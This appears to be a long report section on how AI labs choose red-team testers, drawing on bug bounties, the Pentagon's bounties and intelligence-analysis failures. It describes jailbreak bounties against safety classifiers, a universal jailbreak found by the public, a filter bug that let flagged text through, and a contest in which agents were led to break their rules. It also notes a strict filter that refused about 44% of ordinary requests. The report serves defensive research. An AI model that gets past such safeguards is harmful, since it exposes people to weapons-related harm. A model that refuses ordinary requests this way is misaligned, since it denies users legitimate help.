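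Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that did not appear in the crowd's data. This is direct evidence that the two groups missed different flaws, although the paper gives no count and the staff knew the models well. A lab that replaced its specialists with a crowd would have missed these attacks.

Anthropic published the data, and IMDA drew on the study when designing its 2024 challenge. Weidinger and colleagues compared the study's conversations with their own, with those from the 2023 public contest at DEF CON, and with a sample of real conversations from 2023 that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. A program sorted equal-sized samples into 20 themes. The table shows six of these themes, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

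| Theme | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON contest | *STAR* testers | Users' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Refusals and AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Mathematics | Under 1% | 9% | Under 1% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% | 13% |

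The *STAR* testers wrote mostly about bias because their instructions told them to. The other two groups had more freedom, but each concentrated on a few themes of its own. All three groups hardly covered requests for advice, the largest source of users' complaints. Since three quite different groups had much the same gap, recruiting different people for the same kind of exercise may not have helped.

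Some of the complaints may have concerned answers that were merely unhelpful, which red-teamers had no reason to look for. The *STAR* testers also could not upload files, so they had little chance of finding faults in image analysis. Weidinger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that red-teaming needs broader coverage of the failures that users encounter. A lab could do this cheaply by giving some testers an ordinary task, such as planning a journey or checking a contract, and asking them to report anything that goes wrong.

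### Dangerous knowledge and everyday harm

In tests involving biological and nuclear weapons, rare expertise probably matters more than variety of background. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked about explosives and illegal drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether these people could judge the answers. A tester who knows no chemistry would mistake a confident but useless recipe for a success, and might dismiss a real advance as dull technical detail. The researchers suggested asking specialist organisations to do such tests, and Anthropic later worked with the American nuclear agency on one.

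None of these studies compares experts with laypeople in tests about weapons, so the case for experts rests on what the task requires. That case is still strong, because a tester who cannot recognise a dangerous answer adds little, however unusual their outlook. A more varied group of experts could help, for example one that includes a laboratory technician as well as professors who have not done practical work for years.

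*Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a cybersecurity experiment in penetration testing, in which people try to break into a computer system with permission. Forty testers worked in 20 matched pairs, and one member of each pair could use an AI language model. Among those without AI, the median score was 13, but the best tester scored 158, more than anyone who had AI. With skill this uneven, a lab might gain more from one exceptional attacker than from several average ones.

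Crowds may also never attempt some technical tests. Ganguli and colleagues' models had learned from computer code, but the researchers saw no one try to misuse the models' ability to write programs. They thought they might have seen some attempts if they had invited more specialists.

Testers' background and everyday experience matter more for finding bias and harms that depend on local custom. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that early social media companies relied on their own engineers and employees to decide what was harmful, and often underestimated the harm to women and to racial and sexual minorities. The same could happen in AI, but outsiders have had little chance to study commercial red teams and don't know which harms those teams neglect. Of the 17 practitioners in China interviewed for *Organization Matters*, only two were women and more than half had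 under a year's experience. The sample is small and was recruited partly through personal contacts, so it may not be typical.

Professional experience can matter as much as identity. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. The Brazilian nurse from the earlier example would bring both her knowledge of the language and her experience on a crisis line.

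The two domains overlap. The app that leaked its data when prompted in Khmer had a security flaw, and a team of excellent English-speaking attackers would have taken much longer to expose it. A lab testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks or weapons may therefore need speakers of other languages as well as technical experts.

### Whether demographic variety is a good substitute for variety of viewpoint

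Labs can count testers' countries, ages and genders more easily than they can measure differences in thinking. The objection is that these counts are a poor guide to what any one person will notice. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of treating a group's average as a fact about each member. Even if women on average rate answers as more harmful than men do, a particular woman may be more lenient than most men.

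In Rastogi and colleagues' data, harm scores from different groups overlap substantially. If demographic background had no effect, a person from one group would give the higher score about half the time. Black raters gave an image a higher score for harm to themselves than white raters did 57% of the time, and women gave a higher score than men 55% of the time. The youngest raters gave a higher score than the oldest 50.3% of the time, a difference of almost no practical use in choosing testers.

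Other researchers have found the link between raters' demographics and their ratings weak or dependent on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics did little to predict the *DICES* ratings but predicted ratings well in a larger set of comments, where age mattered most. A review, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), cites research in which race helped predict disagreement about hate speech but gender and education did not. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) found that demographic details guessed from people's survey answers worked about as well as the true ones for predicting individual ratings, perhaps because the survey answers already contained most of the useful information.

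However, a small average difference can hide important disagreements about particular cases. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would pass. Among 450 images chosen for possible bias, simulated panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other raters passed. That number is modest, but these are the flaws a lab hopes to find by widening its pool. Some combinations of age and ethnicity also predicted agreement better than age or ethnicity alone.

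All this evidence concerns ratings. *STAR* offers the best comparison of who finds flaws, and it showed no clear advantage for members of the target group. A tester's demographic background is therefore a weak guide to how many flaws they will find, and a somewhat better guide to whether they will recognise harm to particular groups. Language matters more directly because it determines which conversations a tester can have.

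A lab can ask applicants what work they have done, which languages they use every day and what failures they would look for first, rather than rely on demographic categories. It could also give them all the same short test and choose the people whose findings overlap least.

### Whether automated testers can supply the variety

Another objection is that a lab can now get varied attacks from AI models without giving outsiders access. Automated testers are fast and can try far more inputs than people can. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attempts by AI models to break into a deliberately weak system. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 attempts and fully succeeded in 56% of those attempts. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its attempts. The models typically found their first way in after about 30 seconds.

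These are small models, and stronger ones might combine variety with reliability. But variety in methods of attack is only one kind of variety, so an automated tester can find many ways to produce a known harm without ever identifying a different one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for automation on the grounds that human testers explore only a small part of the possible inputs, but its own method needs explicit rules on diversity and coverage to stop the search from producing repetitive variants. A lab that has never thought about caste is unlikely to include it in those rules.

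*Beyond Automation* offers better evidence because it compares what two groups found. Testers with AI averaged 9.4 serious findings, compared with 4.1 for those without it, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. They made 58 findings that nobody without AI made. The group without AI made 16 findings that the other group missed, 11 of them serious. Any two groups of 20 people would probably differ somewhat by chance, so AI may not have caused all the omissions. The experiment tested people working with AI, not AI working alone, so it supports giving outside testers good tools more than it supports doing without outside testers.

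A lab might instead ask a model to imitate people from different backgrounds. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma model. When they told it which demographic group to represent, the correlation between its ratings and those of real people rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak, since 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking. Larger models may do much better. Researchers can check this with *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, which includes 990 of the *DICES* conversations.

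Human and automated testers are hard to compare fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that open contests attract many beginners, so the average human result understates what skilled people can do. Automated methods may make many times more attempts, so their success rate per attempt is also misleading. Counting the flaws that only one method finds avoids both problems, if each method has a realistic budget and enough time.

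## What bug bounties show about open crowds and vetted pools

Most bug bounties reward only the first person to report each flaw, so their records separate new findings from repeated ones, which few studies of AI testing do. Public bounty programmes are open to anyone, while private ones admit only invited or vetted people, and a lab choosing testers has similar options.

### How a bounty works

An organisation first publishes a scope, which lists the websites, apps or devices that people may attack, the methods they may use and the kinds of flaw that earn a reward. The scope also matters legally, because looking for flaws in someone else's website without permission is technically a felony in the United States, according to Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*. Many programmes therefore include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action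 against testers who follow the rules.

A tester who finds a flaw sends in a report explaining how to reproduce it. Staff at the organisation, or at a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, then triage the report, deciding whether it is valid, new and serious. They reject it if it falls outside the programme's scope or they can't reproduce the flaw. They mark it as a duplicate if someone else has already reported the flaw, and the tester then usually gets nothing. A new flaw earns a reward that depends mainly on its severity, though some programmes offer only public credit.

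Programmes also differ in who controls disclosure. On HackerOne, the organisation decides whether to publish a report. On the Chinese platform Wooyun, testers could report flaws in almost any organisation's website, and Wooyun published any report that the organisation did not deal with within 45 days. *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) compared the two. Wooyun's reports covered about 70 times as many organisations as the 99 with public programmes on HackerOne, according to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*. But many of the organisations reported on Wooyun, especially the smaller ones, were not ready to respond, so publication could expose unfixed flaws.

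### Public and private programmes compared

The most detailed comparison is in *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025), a working paper based on more than 480,000 reports sent to Bugcrowd between 2012 and mid-2021. The table covers the programmes that stayed public or stayed private throughout. The last two rows give testers' average records when they first reported to a programme.

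| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 180 | 2,197 |
| Share of all reports | 50% | 50% |
| Share of new flaws | 41% | 59% |
| Share of serious new flaws | 34% | 66% |
| Share of reward money | 21% | 79% |
| New flaws a tester had already found | 11 | 97 |
| Money a tester had already earned | $1,480 | $27,908 |

The odds that a report described a new flaw were 1.8 times higher in private programmes than in public ones. The odds of a duplicate were 25% lower and the odds of a rejection 33% lower, which saves money because staff have to read every report. Some people in public programmes send many bad ones. By mid-2015, Bugcrowd's most prolific contributor had sent over 1,000 reports, of which staff accepted 4%, according to SecurityWeek's *Invitation-Only Bug Bounty Programs Becoming More Popular*.

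Private programmes found more new flaws per report and more in total, but there were few public programmes, and each found more on average. By the table's figures, the average public programme received about 12 times as many reports as the average private one, and found about nine times as many new flaws and six times as many serious ones. The difference can't be attributed entirely to openness, since public programmes may belong to larger organisations with more to test. Still, an organisation that can handle the triage may prefer a large, noisy crowd to a small group with a better success rate.

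The invited testers had excellent records. Organisations had selected them for skill, which probably explains much of their success. A lab that vets people only for trustworthiness, for example by nationality, government service or familiarity with the staff, has no reason to expect the same improvement.

Private programmes also offer more secrecy, since only the invited testers need to know about the target. Zrahia and colleagues did not measure leaks, so their figures show how restricting entry affects the quality of reports, but not how it affects security.

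One study examined 86 bug bounty programmes that began as private and later opened to everyone. Compared with programmes that stayed private, opening added about 23 reports a week, including six new flaws and seven duplicates. Staff presumably rejected most of the other ten. Ten new testers a week also joined. The surge faded after three or four weeks, but the opened programmes remained more productive than the private ones. Programmes that opened later gained more than those that opened earlier.

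Openness may not account for the whole gain, because these organisations chose when to open and some may have advertised the change or increased their rewards. The new findings also may not all have come from people with unusual backgrounds. Some of the newcomers may have been established experts who had not been invited before. The platform's top 100 testers, out of more than 31,000, earned 44% of all the money, and the leading testers sent about a fifth of their reports to public programmes.

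### Falling returns and new testers

A programme can gain from new testers because the existing ones eventually run out of things to find. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, measured this in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The chance that a tester would find a *k*th flaw in the same programme fell roughly in proportion to *k*^−1.85. The tester's total reward rose with *k*^1.40, which was not fast enough to compensate. They multiplied the two to estimate the expected payoff:

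*k*^−1.85 × *k*^1.40 = *k*^−0.45.

By this measure, trying for a tenth flaw is worth only about 35% as much as trying for the first. When Maillart and colleagues counted each tester's findings across all programmes, the payoff rose slightly with *k*, so testers do better by moving on to another programme, as many did. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a month reduced reports to every existing programme by about one that month.

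The number of flaws a programme found rose in proportion to its number of testers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many testers would find about 2.1 times as many flaws. Doubling a particular crowd might not double its discoveries, because the figure compares different programmes, and large companies may attract more testers and also have more flaws. People searching the same software also duplicate one another's work. About 40% of reports to Bugcrowd's public programmes up to mid-2015 were duplicates.

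Maillart and colleagues advise organisations to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well. They criticise Uber for using its bounty to pick security staff from a larger crowd. They argue that Uber treated testers as interchangeable, when each brings a different combination of skills and habits of thought. They add that private programmes have a harder task because selecting testers is costly and shrinks the pool.

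The data support recruiting new testers more clearly than recruiting different kinds of tester. Maillart and colleagues did not measure anyone's background or thinking, or how long each person searched. A tester may stop finding flaws because of a blind spot, or because a newer programme offers easier money. In the second case, a newcomer with the same training could still find more. The decline also concerns repeated searches of one programme. A new AI model is partly a new target, so a lab's regular testers should recover some of their usefulness with each release, though they may bring the same blind spots each time.

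The same uncertainty applies to Zhao and colleagues' finding that many public programmes on HackerOne received fewer and fewer reports over time. The decline might mean that the programmes' websites were becoming safer, but it would also occur if testers left for newer programmes. A lab should be equally careful before treating a small number of bounty reports as evidence that its model is safe.

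In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of bounties paid to outsiders for finding flaws in Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $3,000 each. Google usually paid little but offered a chance of a large reward, while Mozilla paid fixed amounts. The bounties accounted for 28% of the security flaws that were patched in Chrome and listed in its advisories, and 24% of Firefox's. Finifter and colleagues judged both programmes good value compared with hiring full-time researchers, but most of the flaws still came from other sources, so the bounties did not replace the browsers' own testing.

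Most people who earned a bounty for either browser earned only one. A recruiter who considered only people with previous successes would have missed them when they made their first discovery. An open programme could admit them with little risk because much of the browsers' code was already public and outsiders had few secrets to leak.

Counts of flaws can also overstate the benefit of a bug bounty. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) point out that an organisation's staff might have found some of the reported flaws anyway, before any attacker did. Paying an outsider for these flaws adds little security.

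### Hack the Pentagon

In 2016 the US Department of Defense ran the federal government's first bug bounty, on five of its public websites. The department already paid for conventional security tests but had never invited the public to attack its systems. It excluded critical military systems from the bounty.

The entry rules were light for a defence ministry. Participants had to be "US persons", a category that normally includes permanent residents as well as citizens, and could not be on a list of people under US sanctions. According to *“Hack the Pentagon” Cybersecurity Initiative* (2016), an article in the US Navy magazine CHIPS, only those who submitted a qualifying report had to undergo a basic criminal check, and they could refuse it if they gave up the money. Nobody therefore had to pass the check before testing the websites. This was reasonable because foreign spies and criminals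 could already reach them.

HackerOne ran the programme and arranged for a private firm to do the background checks. The U.S. Digital Service, the government technology team that supported the project, says in *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* that using an outside company also reassured participants who feared the department wanted their details for a database of hackers.

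The bounty ran from 18 April to 12 May. The Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016) gives the main results:

- 1,410 people registered.
- The first report arrived after 13 minutes.
- Participants sent 1,189 reports.
- Staff accepted 138 of these as valid and new.
- The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to participants.

Only about 250 of those who registered reported anything, and about 88% of the reports revealed no new flaw. The cost was still under $1,100 per new flaw. The department estimated that a similar audit by an outside firm would have cost over $1 million, but it did not commission one for comparison. The $150,000 was the cost of the contract, so it probably excludes the time of government staff who held daily calls and fixed the flaws.

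The department's earlier penetration tests had missed all 138 flaws. This is good evidence that opening the work to more people can expose flaws a regular group of testers has overlooked, but it does not show whether the crowd succeeded because its members thought differently or because there were so many of them. Nearly 1,200 participants had never used HackerOne before, and those who received bounties ranged in age from 14 to 53, according to HackerOne's *What Was It Like To Hack the Pentagon?*. Some of them could not have gotten a security clearance. In a later bounty for the Air Force, a 17-year-old reported 30 flaws.

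For internal systems, the department instead hired Synack, a security company that vets its testers closely, to examine targets including a tool for moving files between sensitive networks. About 80 researchers took part in early 2017 and worked more than 2,500 hours, according to U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017). They found the first critical flaw within four hours.

The researchers did not need security clearances. The department built copies of two systems without the classified or sensitive data, so the researchers could attack realistic targets without reaching real secrets. FedScoop's *Pentagon hackers-for-hire take just 4 hours to find critical vulnerability* reports that the testers reached the copies through Synack's own network and that Synack did not tell the government who they were. A Synack executive told Federal News Network that sending all activity through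 its network also gives the company an audit trail.

The programme for sensitive systems was more open to foreigners than the bounty for public websites, which excluded non-Americans living abroad. Its testers came from the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. One was Canadian, according to CNN's *Why the Pentagon wants people to hack it* (2017). The department could relax its nationality rule because it checked individuals more closely and gave them a copy of the system that contained no secrets.

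Synack and its researchers had to keep even the number of flaws they found secret, so outsiders can't compare their success with the crowd's. The contracts are a rough guide to cost. Synack's was worth $4 million and HackerOne's $3 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Hack Us Please X 3* (2018), although Synack used far fewer testers. The largest single reward Synack paid was $30,000.

The department later dropped the nationality rule for its public websites as well. Since November 2016, a standing disclosure policy has let anyone in the world report flaws in them. The policy soon brought in nearly 3,000 reports from more than 600 people, and over 100 of those reports were about serious flaws, according to U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon*.

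### Bounties and contests for AI models

AI companies have mostly used bounties to test safeguards meant to keep models from helping with weapons. The usual target is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers programme offered up to $15,000 per report. The company chose testers partly by having a Claude model score their applications. The testers tried to extract answers to ten questions and worked an estimated 4,720 hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic judged each answer by comparing its detail with what the model would give without safeguards.

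No report showed the protected model answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports showed it answering more than six at this level. When Anthropic required about the same detail as an unprotected model, no report showed more than five answers, and the best tester got six across several reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, so testers could earn money for partial success.

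These results came from a system too strict for ordinary use, which refused about 44% of normal requests to Claude, most of them presumably harmless. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that testers could collect their reward once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. Testers did find a useful flaw of another kind, a software mistake that let a short piece of text through after the filter had flagged it. Someone who tested only the filter would have missed it.

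In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a newer version, which refused far fewer harmless requests. According to the company, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it over about a week. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

The selected group found no universal jailbreak, while the open crowd succeeded in less time. The two results can't be compared fairly, because the public attacked a less restrictive system and had different questions. A fair test would give both groups the same model, questions, rewards and hours.

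OpenAI has kept its biology bounties private. The first, in July 2025, covered ChatGPT Agent, and the later ones had the following terms:

| Model | Applications opened | Challenge | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Five questions | $25,000, later raised to $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | A fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

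For the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties, OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers and also considered new applicants. It later made the GPT-5.5 bounty a permanent private programme that accepts applications at any time (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). The form asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience. This is more open than relying on personal invitations, but asking for an affiliation may discourage people who work alone.

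OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required every participant to sign a confidentiality agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The agreement protected dangerous information, but it left the public dependent on OpenAI to learn whether anyone succeeded. The main prize was only for the first universal jailbreak, and OpenAI could choose whether to pay for partial success. These terms suit a confident specialist better than a newcomer who needs to know that they will be paid for their time.

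Bounty testers get more time than most pre-deployment testers. Testing for the GPT-5.5 bounty ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. That is about 13 weeks, whereas SecureBio had eight days to test the same model.

A much larger open contest in 2025 tested AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or making payments. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, organised it with UK AISI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, and that over 60,000 succeeded. When the researchers later tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

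The contest shows that an open crowd can produce a huge number of attacks and that safeguards for agents were weak at the time. Many of the 60,000 successful attacks may have exploited the same weakness, so participants may have found fewer distinct flaws than that number suggests. Like the Pentagon's copies, the simulated settings let strangers attack realistic systems without risking anyone's money or data.

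### Why software bounties are an imperfect guide

A software flaw is usually easier to define than an AI flaw. For example, staff can check whether a visitor can read another customer's records by repeating the reported steps. Whether an AI's answer about weapons is dangerous depends on how detailed and accurate it is. In Anthropic's programme, the most successful reports mainly exploited the scoring method, and some earned high marks for answers that would have had little practical use. Duplicate AI reports are also harder to identify, since two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness.

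For this reason, AI bounties often use a short list of fixed questions, which makes payment fairer but limits what testers look for. If the Brazilian nurse joined a biology bounty and noticed bad advice in Portuguese about overdoses, her report would be out of scope. Such a bounty can attract people who attack a model in varied ways, but it gives them no reason to report unexpected harms. A lab that wants those reports would have to pay for them and employ people who can judge them.

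AI flaws are also harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. Ash Carter, then the defence secretary, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations* that the Pentagon had repaired all 138 flaws within little more than a month of its pilot. A programmer can often correct faulty code without affecting the rest of a website, but when a lab trains a model to refuse one harmful prompt, a slightly different prompt may still work, and a stricter filter may block harmless requests. Knowledge of a jailbreak can therefore remain dangerous for longer than knowledge of an ordinary software flaw.

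Evidence of a flaw in an AI model can itself be harmful. A company can usually publish a report on a website flaw safely once it has fixed the flaw, but if a tester gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the explanation remains dangerous even after the lab has blocked the prompt. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by choosing questions whose answers would not be hazardous. Automatic publication after 45 days, as on Wooyun, would be reckless for a report that contained instructions for a real weapon.

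Bug bounties differ from pre-release testing mainly in access. Most bounties test systems that the public can already use, and OpenAI had released both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before it opened their biology bounties. Strangers who join such a bounty gain little beyond what ordinary users have, except legal permission and perhaps some technical information. Giving testers access to an unreleased model also gives them the chance to leak it, so the lab has to weigh their likely findings against that risk. The success of public bounties therefore doesn't show that a lab could safely open an unreleased model to everyone.

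The Pentagon could remove the secrets from a copy of its file-transfer system, but a lab can't do this with a new model, because the model's abilities are part of what the lab wants to keep secret. The lab can sometimes test a new safeguard on an older model instead. Anthropic, for example, put its prototype filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already public. Hundreds of outsiders could then attack the unfinished defence without seeing an unreleased model, though they could not find flaws that only the next model would have.

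## What intelligence agencies learned about cleared analysts and outside critics

Intelligence agencies face much the same problem as a lab with an unreleased model, because their people must work with real secrets rather than redacted copies. Their analysts judge incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence about other countries. Each analyst must hold a security clearance, which excludes nearly all foreigners and discourages many citizens with foreign ties. After several bad mistakes, investigators and historians blamed officials for thinking too much alike, and governments looked for ways to encourage disagreement while still vetting people.

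Much of the evidence comes from famous failures. Their investigators already knew how events had turned out, and agencies tend to keep their successes secret for longer. The cases can therefore show how a vetted group goes wrong, but not how often.

### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's southern coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days, killing more than 100 and capturing about 1,200.

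The CIA's planners hoped that the Bay of Pigs landing would encourage Cubans to turn against Castro. Experts elsewhere in the government had reason to doubt this, but few of them knew about the plan. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, kept it from the agency's own analysts, including their head, Robert Amory. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the government's most authoritative intelligence estimates, wrote in March 1961 that Castro was likely to grow stronger, but nobody had asked him what that meant for an invasion.

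Roger Hilsman, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, heard about the plan by chance. In his memoir *To Move a Nation* (1967), he recalls asking Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, to let the bureau's Cuba specialists study it. Rusk refused because so few people were allowed to know. The specialists already held clearances, but they were excluded under the "need to know" rule, which lets even a cleared person see a secret only if their own work requires it.

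A fresh reader might also have noticed a problem with the escape route. The first plan was to land near Trinidad, a town at the foot of the Escambray Mountains, where the exiles could hide if the attack failed. Kennedy wanted a less conspicuous landing, so the planners moved it to the Bay of Pigs, about 80 miles away across swamps. The psychologist Irving Janis wrote in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that the president's advisers went on assuming the exiles could reach the mountains.

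Senior officers had reviewed the Trinidad plan and given it a "fair chance" of success. The general who led the review later said he had meant about 30%, but Kennedy received the phrase without the number.

Some critics did reach the president. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion at a meeting in early April. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, opposed it in memos but said little in the meetings, and later regretted not speaking up. Janis used the episode as a leading example of groupthink. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, criticised the agency for not asking capable officers outside the project for an objective assessment.

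Bissell instead put much of the blame on Kennedy's decision to cancel air strikes meant to destroy the rest of Castro's air force. More strikes might have kept the exiles on the beach longer, but they would still have faced a far larger army. But outside critics might not have stopped the invasion, since Kennedy went ahead despite Fulbright's objections.

The secrecy did little to hide the operation from Castro. Newspapers in Guatemala and the United States had written about the exiles' training, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page ten days before the landing. The restrictions kept more from Hilsman's specialists than from Cuba. A lab can check its own rules by working out who would learn less because of them.

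### Team B

Fifteen years later the CIA did the opposite and invited critics in. Some American conservatives believed the agency underestimated the Soviet Union. A board of outside advisers to the president proposed that independent experts examine the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts and write a rival assessment. William Colby, the agency's director, rejected the proposal in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976.

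The CIA set up three outside panels, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The name "Team B" usually refers to the last of these, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had chosen people known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official one. The CIA did not set up a matching panel of people who thought it exaggerated the threat.

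Team B accused the CIA of relying too much on what it could count, such as missiles in satellite photographs, and too little on what Soviet leaders wrote and said. It also accused analysts of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent reasons as they do. Team B believed that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and nuclear superiority rather than a balance of forces. It thought they might expect to gain that superiority within ten years.

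Several of the panel's more specific judgements turned out badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It also looked for evidence that the Soviet navy could track submarines without relying on sound. When it found no such system in service, it suggested that this might mean the navy had already deployed one in secret, reasoning that no evidence could have counted against.

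In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1976, more slowly than the agency had thought. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of Soviet policy, later judged that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong and that its corrections always made the threat look larger.

Pipes defended the exercise by arguing that the panel's main subject was Soviet intentions, not numbers of weapons. Defenders also point out that the CIA had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. After the Cold War, they found support in Warsaw Pact plans that called for using nuclear weapons early in a European war. Those plans suggest that Soviet commanders thought about nuclear war differently from many Americans, but they do not show that political leaders expected to win one. The warning about mirror-imaging was reasonable, even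 though the panel drew poor conclusions from it.

In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the make-up of the Team B panel because it represented only part of the range of expert opinion. Pipes and the other members were outsiders with clearances, expertise and the freedom to disagree. But they shared a blind spot of their own, and the organisers had chosen them for the belief that produced it. Despite the clearances, accounts of the exercise appeared in the press before the end of 1976.

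### Iraq and the WMD commission

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons and no active nuclear programme. In 2005 the WMD commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

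CIA analysts mistakenly thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, correctly thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets. The agencies also mistakenly believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. They relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and American officers had hardly met. Some CIA officers doubted him, but their doubts did not reach everyone who used his claims.

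The commissioners found no sign that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, though they thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. Their mandate did not cover how politicians used the intelligence, so they did not settle the argument over political influence.

The people who were right about the tubes held clearances and worked for the government. The vetted pool therefore already contained different views, but the agencies gave too little weight to the best-informed one. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion, because Iraq's past behaviour made it reasonable to suspect hidden weapons. If he is right, adding different analysts might have improved the caveats more than the main judgement.

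The commission recommended that analysts routinely develop competing explanations and that some offices specialise in independent analysis. It also proposed a non-profit research institute through which agencies could consult outside experts.

### Whether recruitment and vetting made the CIA uniform

In *Constructing Cassandra* (2013), Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn examine four events that surprised the CIA: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Iranian revolution of 1979, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of September 11. They argue that in each case some people inside or outside the CIA had seen the danger, but the agency's culture made their warnings hard to accept.

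Jones and Silberzahn describe an agency culture of similar staff, strong faith in scientific methods, a preference for secrets over public information, and a desire for consensus. They say the staff were similar because recruiters looked for candidates like themselves, security officers were wary of people with unusual lives or foreign connections, and those who joined learned the same habits. A group like this may find it hard to imagine why an ayatollah's sermons would bring millions of people onto the streets.

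The four failures do not prove that similarity among staff caused them, because the same staff also made correct predictions. Warnings are also easier to recognise afterwards, and an agency that had acted on every lone warning would have raised many false alarms. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous and decision-makers have their own beliefs. Jervis, who reviewed the Iranian case for the CIA, put more weight on the small number of analysts, limited information and assumptions that ordinary evidence could hardly disprove.

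These explanations are compatible. Analysts rely more on assumptions when evidence is thin, and people with similar lives tend to make similar assumptions. But nobody has compared an agency whose staff are alike with a more varied one working on the same questions, so it is hard to know how much vetting is to blame.

### Attempts to build in disagreement

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range weapons, and had explained away the signs of war. The service later created one of the best-known remedies for such mistakes, a small devil's advocate department that argues against prevailing views even when its members agree with them. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, explains in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that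 experienced officers staff the department and send its papers directly to senior decision-makers. Ordinary analysts can also send dissenting memos.

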